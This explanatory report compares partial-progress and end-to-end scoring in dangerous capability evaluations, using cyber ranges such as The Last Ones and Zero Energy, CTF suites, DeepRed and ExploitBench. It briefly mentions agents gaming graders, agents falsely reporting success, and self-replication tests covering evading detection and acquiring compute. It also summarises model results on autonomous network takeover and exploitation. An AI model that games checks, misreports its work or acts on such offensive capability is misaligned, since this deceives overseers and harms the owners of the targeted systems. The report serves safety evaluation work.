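# Partial-progress metrics versus end-to-end success in dangerous capability evaluations

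## What do dangerous capability evaluations score, and what are the choices?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do, or help a person do, something that causes severe harm. A common example is breaking into a company's network and taking it over. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on new models. The results help developers decide whether to release a model, who gets access to it and what protections it needs.

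*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses dangerous capability evaluations. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for a kind of misuse and check whether the model scores highly on them. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm and so needs no special protections. That argument only works if the developer has named a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and has tied that threshold to a score on the test. Most developers' policies contain such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

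Evaluators have a record of everything an AI system did in each attempt at a long attack. They can score these attempts by how far the system got on average, whether it ever reached the end, or how much it would help a human attacker along the way. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about how dangerous the system is.

### How an agent attempts a task

A language model on its own only produces text. To test it on work that takes many actions, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, carries out its commands and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are an agent. Evaluators give the agent a goal, and it issues a command, reads the result and issues another, sometimes hundreds of times. A run, or attempt, lasts from the start until the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. Software engineers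 often call this a "trial", as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

The budget usually limits how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model may process in one run. Evaluators can also cap the time, the money or the number of turns. A turn is one round of command and response. Some evaluators call a turn a "step", which can be confusing because "step" also means the smallest scored unit of progress through a task. An agent might need fifty turns to complete one such step.

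Capping the tokens a model can use in each run affects its score. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An increase of that size could move a model across a capability threshold even though the model itself hasn't changed.

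Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. METR launches six independent runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment, since files left from an earlier run can help or hinder a later one.

When a run ends, a grader, usually a program, checks the final state of the environment, which may differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the database holds no reservation. Similarly, an agent that says it has stolen a file gets no credit if the file never left the server. Some agents satisfy the grader without doing the task, so METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary before it analyses the results.

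### What the tests look like

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. The agent connects to a vulnerable server and has to exploit its weaknesses to find a string of text, the flag, that the evaluators have hidden there. Ghanem (2025) notes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that evaluators like the format because grading only requires comparing two pieces of text. A CTF suite contains many such tasks, in fields such as cryptography or reverse engineering, and often sorts them by the level of skill a human would need.

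The drawback is that grading is all or nothing, so an agent that found the weakness but got the last command wrong scores zero, the same as one that made no progress. Evaluators therefore began to split puzzles into checkpoints or read the logs to see how far each run got. Ghanem also criticizes CTFs because most involve only Linux servers on a small, flat network where every machine can reach every other, and because they contain few of the false trails that slow a real intrusion.

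A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps into an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network. Its 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The institute also marks milestones, named checkpoints that often cover several steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes another range with nine flags in sequence, which resembles a series of linked capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

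Steps and milestones are specific to a particular test, while a stage is a general phase of an attack, such as reconnaissance, initial access or moving between machines. Developers tend to take their lists of stages from existing security frameworks such as the Cyber Kill Chain, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers. Because the stages are shared across tests, evaluators can compare two ranges stage by stage even if one has 32 steps and the other has nine.

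Ranges are still easier than real networks. The UK AI Security Institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. An agent that completes such a range has shown that it can take over a weakly defended network once it is inside, but not that it could take over a well-defended one.

Autonomy evaluations test whether an agent can complete long tasks without human help. They mainly address the risk of AI systems speeding up AI development or operating beyond human control, rather than the risk of criminal users. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. A typical long task might be debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. METR also estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying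 skilled people to do it. It combines these estimates with a model's results to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%.

Other autonomy tasks deal with self-replication, where an AI system copies itself onto new computers. The UK AI Security Institute tests parts of this separately, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. To spread in the real world, a system would have to do these things in order and without being noticed, so a good average over the separate tasks doesn't show whether it could complete the whole sequence.

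### How evaluators turn runs into scores

**Average steps completed** is the mean number of steps reached over all runs, including failed ones. If *n* runs reach *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ steps, the score is (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*. This metric is useful because it rises long before any run succeeds. Anthropic argues for partial credit in general with the example of a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. It argues that this agent is better than one that fails immediately, and that the score should reflect the difference.

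A plain average of the steps completed gives every step the same weight, although one may take a human two minutes and another half a day. It also ties the score to the route the designers had in mind. Agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for, which is why Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced over the path it took. If steps are scored, the scoring rule needs to specify how to credit an agent that skips four of them by finding a shortcut.

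**Full completions** avoid this problem because they count only whether a run achieves end-to-end success, meaning that it reaches the final objective without human help. The completion rate is the share of runs that do so. Evaluators can also report best-of-*n*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *n* runs succeeds. (The probability of this for *k* runs is called pass@k.) The completion rate measures how reliably an agent succeeds, while best-of-*n* measures whether it can succeed at all, which may matter more if an attacker can easily try again and only needs to get in once.

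In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) object to pass/fail scoring in general because a system that can do 90% of a process correctly, but fails at the last step, receives a zero. The score gives no warning of how close the system is to succeeding.

**Per-stage uplift** is how much an AI system improves an attacker's success, speed or cost at one stage, compared with working without it. This comparison is hard to make because running an agent alone shows what the agent can do, but not what the attacker could have done without it. To measure uplift directly, researchers run a controlled trial, or uplift study, in which some people use the AI system and others use only existing tools such as a search engine.

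Such trials are slow, so evaluators often use the agent's success rate on each part of the task as a proxy. But if an agent always gets stuck at the second step of a range, its runs provide no evidence about the fifth. The UK AI Security Institute addressed this in one of its ranges by testing models on flags in isolation.

### Two models on one task

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a six-step task requires an agent to map a company's network (step 1), find a machine with a known flaw (2), break into it (3), gain administrator rights (4), move to the server that holds the customer database (5) and copy the database out (6). Evaluators give two models ten runs each.

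Model A stops after step 5 in all ten runs. It reaches the database each time but never extracts it. Model B completes the task in three runs. In the other seven, it stops after step 2, having found the flawed machine but failed to break in.

A averages 50 / 10 = 5.0 steps, and B averages (3 × 6 + 7 × 2) / 10 = 32 / 10 = 3.2 steps.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed (of 6) | 5.0 | 3.2 |
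| Completion rate | 0% | 30% |
| Best of ten runs | not solved | solved |
| Success with a person who can do only step 6 | 100% | 30% |

A has a much higher average than B, but B has more completions. Both figures are correct. However, none of B's runs ended near its average of 3.2 steps, because they all ended at either two or six. A reader who saw only the average would think B usually gets about halfway, and would not know that it had stolen the database three times.

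The last row adds a human attacker who knows how to smuggle data past a company's filters but can do nothing else on the list. Alone, this person always fails. With A, the person succeeds every time, because A always reaches the point where that skill is all that is needed. With B, the person succeeds in three runs out of ten, all of which B would have completed by itself.

The ranking can flip again with a different attacker. Someone who can do only step 3 gains nothing from A, which already completes step 3 and then fails at step 6. But that person could complete step 3 in the seven runs where B stalled, and if B then continued as it did in its three successful runs, the pair would succeed every time. Uplift therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and any single figure for it is based on an assumption about the kind of attacker.

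The reason A stops also matters. If it lacks the knowledge to copy the data out, more attempts will probably not help. If it runs out of tokens on the way to step 6, a larger budget could raise its completion rate from 0% to 100%. The scores are identical in both cases, so evaluators would have to read the run records to tell them apart.

### The same runs under different rules

Suppose one developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model averages at least four of the six steps. Model A meets that threshold, but model B does not, even though it completed the attack three times. A second developer requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds end to end in 10% of runs. Under that rule, B needs the stronger safeguards, while A can be released with ordinary ones even though it brings every user to within one step of the database.

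Which of these rules makes sense depends on which risk the developer is worried about. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most company thresholds for cyber risk are variations on two concerns, that AI will enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks and that AI will carry out whole attacks with no human involved. Gekker and colleagues consider full completion suited to assessing the risk from models that act on their own, and success on the separate parts of a task suited to assessing the risk from models that help people. By that reasoning, B is the greater concern as an autonomous attacker and A is the greater concern as an assistant to anyone who can handle step 6, so a developer worried about both risks needs both scores.

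Companies also differ in how they word their thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same capability can meet one company's threshold and miss another's, because one threshold is about what the model can do and the other is about how much extra harm would follow.

Gekker and colleagues also want evaluators to agree on the threshold while designing the test, and to leave no room for debate once the results are in. Otherwise, as the example shows, someone who has seen the runs of A and B and wants either model to pass can find a reasonable score on which it does.

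## What does the average number of steps completed show in a cyber range?

The UK AI Security Institute publishes both average steps completed and full completions for The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, so readers can compare the two scores on the same runs. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, separate segments an intruder has to cross between. Experts built weaknesses into it and arranged them into one chain of 32 steps. The agent starts with a connection to the network, so the chain covers only what an intruder does once inside.

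The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. An agent must get through ordinary computer systems before it reaches the operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery.

### Results on the first two ranges

No model had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, before April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, averaged 16 steps. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of the runs.

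Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, before it could try to attack the industrial equipment. The result is therefore not evidence that the model is bad at attacking such equipment.

The institute later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a completion rate, but the Cooling Tower result is a clear change. It came without a new model release, so there are two sets of results under the name "Mythos Preview".

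### Different runs can have the same average

Mythos Preview's first ten runs completed an average of 22 steps, or 220 in total. Three runs completed all 32 steps, accounting for 96 of the total, so the other seven completed 124 steps, or about 17.7 each. If the published mean of 22 is rounded to the nearest whole step, the average for those seven runs could be anywhere from 17.0 to 18.4. In general, if a share *p* of runs completes a range of *N* steps and the mean over all runs is *m*, the failed runs average (*m* − *pN*) / (1 − *p*) steps.

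Mythos Preview averaged 17.7 steps in the runs it didn't finish, while Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. Most of the six-step gap between the models' overall averages therefore comes from Mythos Preview's three completed runs. If those runs had also stopped at 17.7 steps, it would have been only 1.7 steps ahead instead of six.

This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview, because it removes that model's best runs but keeps all of Opus 4.6's. Still, Mythos Preview usually got a bit further and sometimes completed every step, so anyone who reads the averages of 22 and 16 as "usually gets six steps further" has probably misunderstood the difference.

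Very different sets of runs could produce the average of 17.7. Each row below describes ten runs with a mean of exactly 22 steps.

| How ten runs could end | Completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stop at step 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Three finish, five stop at step 18, two at step 17 | 3 | 22 |
| Three finish, three stop at step 28, four at step 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Six finish, four stop at step 7 | 6 | 22 |

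Only the two middle rows fit the number of completions the institute reported. If the failed runs all ended around step 17 or 18, a single obstacle there probably stopped them, and a model that learned to get past it might complete the range far more often. If three of the failed runs ended at step 28, the model took over the network or came close in six runs out of ten, and the other four failed much earlier.

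The last row has six completions, as many as the newer checkpoint achieved, so Mythos Preview could in principle have doubled its completions from three to six with no change in its average. But the average probably rose. If the newer checkpoint's four failed runs also averaged 17.7 steps, its overall average would be about 26, only about four steps higher than the earlier checkpoint's.

### How the average grows with the token budget

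The institute charts these results with the number of tokens used so far on the horizontal axis and the average number of steps completed on the vertical axis. For a single run, the line would look like a staircase. It stays flat while the agent works on a step, goes up by one when the agent completes it and never comes down. Averaging ten runs gives a smoother line. A shaded band around the line shows the range from the worst run to the best at each token count, and grey horizontal lines mark the milestones. The ninth and last milestone is full network takeover, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

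The height of the line at any point is the average number of steps the model would have completed if the evaluators had stopped every run at that number of tokens. The averages of 16 and 22 are the values at the right-hand edge, at 100 million tokens. The lines for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, so a somewhat larger budget would probably not have helped them much. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps when it reached 100 million tokens, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that it would have gone further with more. Its average of 22 steps shows what it can do with that budget, and the most it can do could be a good deal higher.

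A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker who expected to profit from a break-in could easily pay for a run several times as long.

The chart can mislead because the number of runs behind a line can change partway along. The line for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. If the 15 runs averaged nine steps at the changeover and the five averaged eleven, the line would jump by two steps without any agent having made progress. The institute marks the changeover with a dashed vertical line for this reason. GPT-4o had no runs beyond 10 million tokens, so the chart doesn't show whether its line would have stayed flat up to 100 million.

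The upper edge of the shaded band reaches 32 as soon as one run finishes, and it looks the same whether one run finished or nine did. The band also tends to be wider for a model with 15 runs than for a model with five, because more runs give more chances of an unusually good or bad one. A run that finishes early stops using tokens, so evaluators have to keep counting it at 32 for the rest of the chart. If they dropped it, the average would fall just because the best run had ended.

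### Why an agent stalls

The results for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 show how much the token budget can affect a ranking. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model the institute had tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. If evaluators had stopped every run at a small token budget, they might have ranked GLM-5.2 first.

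An agent could stall at this point because the next step needs a technique it doesn't know. It could also know the technique but lose track of a long task, for instance by forgetting a password it found several steps earlier or repeating an attack that has already failed. The line on the chart goes flat in both cases, and the AI Security Institute says it can't tell from the lines alone which happened.

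The cause matters because the remedies differ. A person with the missing skill could get the agent past the first kind of obstacle. Better software around the model, such as a tool that keeps organised notes, might be enough for the second kind, and an attacker could add such software without waiting for a new model.

Some evidence suggests that planning was GLM-5.2's problem. On the institute's narrow cyber tasks, which test single skills, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. If the two models have similar skills but one gets further in a long attack, planning is a natural explanation. But the narrow tasks may not test a skill GLM-5.2 needed after step 11. The institute also treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

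Evaluators could test this directly by starting a new run at the obstacle, with an empty history and all the passwords and access the agent should have collected by then. If the agent succeeds from there, it has the skill and probably failed earlier because the run was long. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill.

Another approach is to build many ranges of different lengths. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that joins single-vulnerability environments into larger networks, where the attacker must use each captured machine to reach the next. The system produced 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains. The leading agents tested were much better at making an early break-in than at continuing an attack across several machines. This fits the idea that length itself makes an attack harder, although a longer chain is also more likely to include a step the agent can't do.

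Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, found something similar in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used systems, but *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it did worse on tasks that required coherent reasoning over a long period.

### Some steps are much harder than others

The average gives every step equal weight, regardless of how long it takes. Completing 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, which would take an expert 20 hours in total, is equivalent to nearly 14 hours of expert work only if the steps take about equally long.

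Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score how hard each step of an attack scenario is. Before any model is tested, the scenario's designers split it into steps and rate each step on five skills: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people) and operational security (staying hidden). The scale normally runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human ability. A newcomer to security research could handle a step rated below 4, while a step rated 9 or more requires top-level skill.

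If the five ratings for a step are *c*₁ to *c*₅, the score for that step is

ln(exp(*c*₁) + exp(*c*₂) + … + exp(*c*₅) − 4)

Here exp(*c*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *c*, and ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. The exponentials make the highest rating count for far more than the others. A step rated 3.0 for writing exploits and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2 overall, well below the ratings' sum of 4.9. Two ratings of 3.0 give 3.7. A skill that isn't needed for a step is rated 0, which would still add 1 to the sum because exp(0) equals 1. Subtracting 4 corrects for this.

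Irregular combines the scores of the *n* steps, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, in the same way, and adds a rating *P* for the planning that the whole operation demands:

*P*/5 + ln(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ) − (*n* − 1))

Dividing *P* by 5 means that planning can add at most two points. Irregular describes this limit as its current best estimate.

For example, Irregular scored the difficulty of a ten-step scenario based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step is step 8, using stolen passwords to move to a second machine, which scores 3.4. Step 7, collecting data from the first machine and sending it out, scores 3.0, while step 9, collecting data from the second machine, scores only 0.8. Planning is rated 4.2, which adds 0.84, and the whole scenario scores 5.4.

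The formula also shows roughly how much each step contributes to the difficulty. A step with score *s* adds exp(*s*) − 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, which is about 19 for step 7, 29 for step 8 and 1.2 for step 9, out of about 95 for all ten steps. Steps 7 and 8 together therefore make up about half of the difficulty, and step 9 about 1%. If evaluators counted steps instead, steps 7 and 8 would be worth 20% together and step 9 would be worth 10%. By that count, an agent that stopped after step 6 would score 60% without completing either of the two hardest steps.

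Weighting steps by difficulty would fix part of this problem, but the weights are debatable. The formula assumes that each extra point multiplies difficulty by about 2.72, and a smaller multiple would make the hard steps count for less. Designers also choose the ratings by judgement, although Irregular provides reference tables and has colleagues review the scores. The scale measures difficulty for people, but models find some of those hard tasks easy and struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. The highest-rated step therefore isn't necessarily where an agent will stall.

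None of the example's ten steps scores above 3.4, so a newcomer could handle each one separately. The scenario as a whole still scores in the range that requires an experienced researcher, even without the extra points for long-range planning, because so many easy steps add up. A single number for the scenario can't show whether the difficulty comes from one hard step or many easy ones, so Irregular publishes each step's score alongside the total.

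### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has a route that its designers planted for the agent to find. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

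The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run except a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, never succeeded.

| Model | Successes in finished runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
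| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports often led with that run, but the medians are a better guide to a typical run.

A setup mistake made the test easier than the institute had planned by giving the agents too much access to the company's internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore strong evidence that both Astra models can take over a network like this from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

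The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the public wouldn't get the same results from the released product. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had less to search but also fewer ways in.

The most important gap is that Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to investigate alerts or remove the intruder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this could matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts on both Irregular's short network-attack challenges and its challenges for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that required evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. A range without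 human defenders hardly tests evasion, the skill that had barely improved. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't show that it could breach every well-protected system.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored six percentage points below GPT-6 Astra on the short network-attack challenges, but it failed every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. The comparison is loose because the two organisations used different tests, but it shows that a model can be slightly behind another on separate tasks yet fail a long one that the other completes.

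The count of zero also does not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. The institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and a measure of partial progress would help show how likely that is.

### Counting steps when nobody planned the route

A measure of steps completed is hard to define for Zero Energy because the range has no planned attack. The Last Ones has a list of 32 steps because its designers planned the attack, but in Zero Energy the Astra models had to work out their own. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen agents do in its ranges before.

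Scoring runs against the steps of one successful run can be misleading, because agents can take routes of different lengths to the same target. An agent that reaches the target in 40 steps has got no further than one that reaches it in 15. If a failed run followed a path that no agent has ever completed, nobody knows how many steps were left. An agent looking for a way in may also show no visible progress for hours. It may have ruled out nine ideas and be close to finding a tenth that works, but it would score zero because it has captured nothing. On a range that requires this kind of search, the average number of steps might hardly rise until the agent found the way in.

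A more promising option is to score what the agent controls, regardless of how it got there. Evaluators could check whether the agent has a working password, administrator rights on one machine, administrator rights across the network and access to the protected data. These milestones apply to many routes, and a program can check them. But four or five milestones measure progress much less finely than 32 steps, and an agent might still skip one, for example by reaching the data without controlling the whole network.

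Skipped steps can also make the score ambiguous on a planned route. Suppose an agent on The Last Ones completes steps 1 to 8, finds a shortcut straight to step 20 and stops after step 24. It scores 8 + 5 = 13 if evaluators count only the steps it performed, and 24 if they count the furthest step it reached. Under the first method, the agent loses points for finding a better route than the designers did. Under the second, it gets credit for eleven steps it never attempted. The furthest step is the better measure of how close the agent came to taking over the network, while the number of steps performed is the better measure of which skills it has demonstrated. A few such shortcuts could move a model's average by several steps.

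The accidental foothold in Zero Energy was also a shortcut, but the evaluators created it and every run could use it. If the range had numbered steps, they could have subtracted the ones the foothold let agents skip, but with only a completion count, they have to fix the fault and rerun the test to find out how much it helped.

Both Astra models reached the end in every finished run, so neither score can separate them, and even a perfect count of steps would have given both the maximum. Only time and cost distinguish them in the table. At the median, GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less.

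## How much does partial credit change capture-the-flag results?

Capture-the-flag grading is normally all or nothing, but the score for a whole suite also depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks and reports the average success rate. Other evaluators report best-of-*n*, which counts a task as solved if any of *n* attempts succeeds.

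Irregular used both conventions in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The model solved 20 of 22 "atomic" challenges (91%), which are short tasks with a narrow scope, at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These two headline results are not directly comparable, because the first is a best-of-*n* score and the second is an average. The model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long scenarios, so its best-of-*n* score there was 90%, close to the 91% for short tasks.

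If the average success rate weights every scenario equally, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the nine scenarios it could solve. On the atomic challenges, it never failed at network attacks or exploitation, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been about evading detection.

Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest tier, Elite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that this tier has only seven challenges. Without partial credit, the Elite result doesn't show how close either model came to solving one.

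All-or-nothing scores also depend on how much of an attack the designers require for success. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary browser, an attacker using the same exploit would still have to escape the sandbox.

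### Splitting a task into parts

Cybench was one of the first widely used suites to offer partial credit. It has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Its designers also wrote subtasks, which *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to evaluate agents in more detail and to guide them.

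Guided and unguided runs produce different scores. In an unguided run, the agent gets only the final goal. In a guided run, it also gets a series of smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and evaluators can score each answer. The questions make the task easier because they indicate what to look for next. An agent that finds the flag only with guidance probably has most of the skills it needs but can't plan the attack. Guidance can also hurt if it draws the agent away from an approach that would have worked.

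Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models. Claude Mythos was the first to complete every task, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Partial credit doesn't help here, since a model that solves every task gets full marks with or without it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the confusion this caused in spring 2026. Scores on many of the benchmarks people used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

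Another approach is to make each part a separate task. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could detect, exploit and patch 40 real vulnerabilities that had earned their finders a reward. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% but exploited only 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Averaging the two scores would give Codex CLI 61%, nearly twice its exploit rate. Partial credit for a dangerous capability should therefore cover only work that an attacker needs to do.

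### DeepRed and milestones from published solutions

Al-Kaswan and colleagues built the DeepRed suite to score ordinary, unguided runs. It has ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty from HackMyVM, a website of deliberately vulnerable virtual machines for practice. The agent controls an attacker's machine and has up to 60 turns to gain root access (full control) on the target and read the flag.

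People who solve these challenges often publish writeups of their solutions. The researchers split each writeup into a sequence of milestones, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, getting a command line on the target and gaining higher privileges. Each milestone describes a result, so the agent can use any tool to reach it. The score is the share of milestones the agent reaches.

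In the HelpDesk challenge, for example, the attacker gets a website to reveal a private file, recovers a password and then abuses a program that runs with administrator rights. An agent that recovers the password and gets no further still earns credit for everything up to that point.

Finding out which milestones an agent reached requires reading its logs. Four people labelled 60 runs, with two people on each run. Labelling a run often took several hours at first and just under an hour once they knew the challenges. The researchers then automated the labelling with two language models. The first summarises the log, and the second uses the summary to mark each milestone as reached or not.

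They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78. In the best automated pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, reaching 0.72 against the human labels.

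If two raters each mark 20% of milestones as reached, which is close to what a typical model achieved, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of labels by chance. A kappa of 0.72 then corresponds to about 91% agreement, and 0.78 to about 93%. So the automated judge agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other.

That still leaves about nine disagreements in every 100 milestones, when agents reach only about 20 of them. If the judge wrongly credits milestones as often as it wrongly denies them, the errors mostly cancel out in the average. If it only makes errors of the first kind, a true score of 20% could be recorded as high as 29%. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these cases. The figure of 0.72 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of twelve model combinations using the same human labels.

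The judges' performance depended heavily on the summaries. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them, all four judges did worse than chance, including Grok itself at −0.33. When Grok judged summaries by Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 0.71. A judge can't give credit for evidence that is missing from the summary or distorted in it.

### How partial credit ranks the models in DeepRed

GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of milestones on average over three runs per challenge. Four models scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, scored 5%.

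In preliminary tests, no agent captured a root flag on any of DeepRed's ten challenges, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every model in those tests a zero. DeepRed therefore shows that partial credit can separate models that would otherwise tie. Because the paper doesn't rank models by solve rate, it can't show whether the models that reach the most milestones would also solve the most challenges.

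The middle of the ranking is also uncertain. Devstral 2512 averaged 21% (reported range 16% to 27%) and Palmyra X5 averaged 20% (14% to 25%). Those ranges mostly overlap, and judge error could easily exceed the one-point difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's lead is much more certain, because the bottom of its range, 29%, is above the top of every other model's.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because the researchers only included models below a fairly low price limit and 60 turns is a short run by the standards of most cyber ranges.

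### Scoring an exploit with code

ExploitBench avoids the need for a judge. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave agents 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each bug, the agent gets the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. A program checks the result for 16 capabilities. (The paper calls these "flags", but they are unrelated to the hidden strings in a CTF.)

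The capabilities form five tiers, and the table splits the top tier in two. For each tier, it shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one of the tier's capabilities in any of three runs.

| What the exploit does (number of capabilities) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code (2) | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
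| Triggers the bug (3) | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| Controls memory inside V8's sandbox (4) | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gets at memory outside the sandbox (5) | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program (1) | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the attacker's own code (1) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

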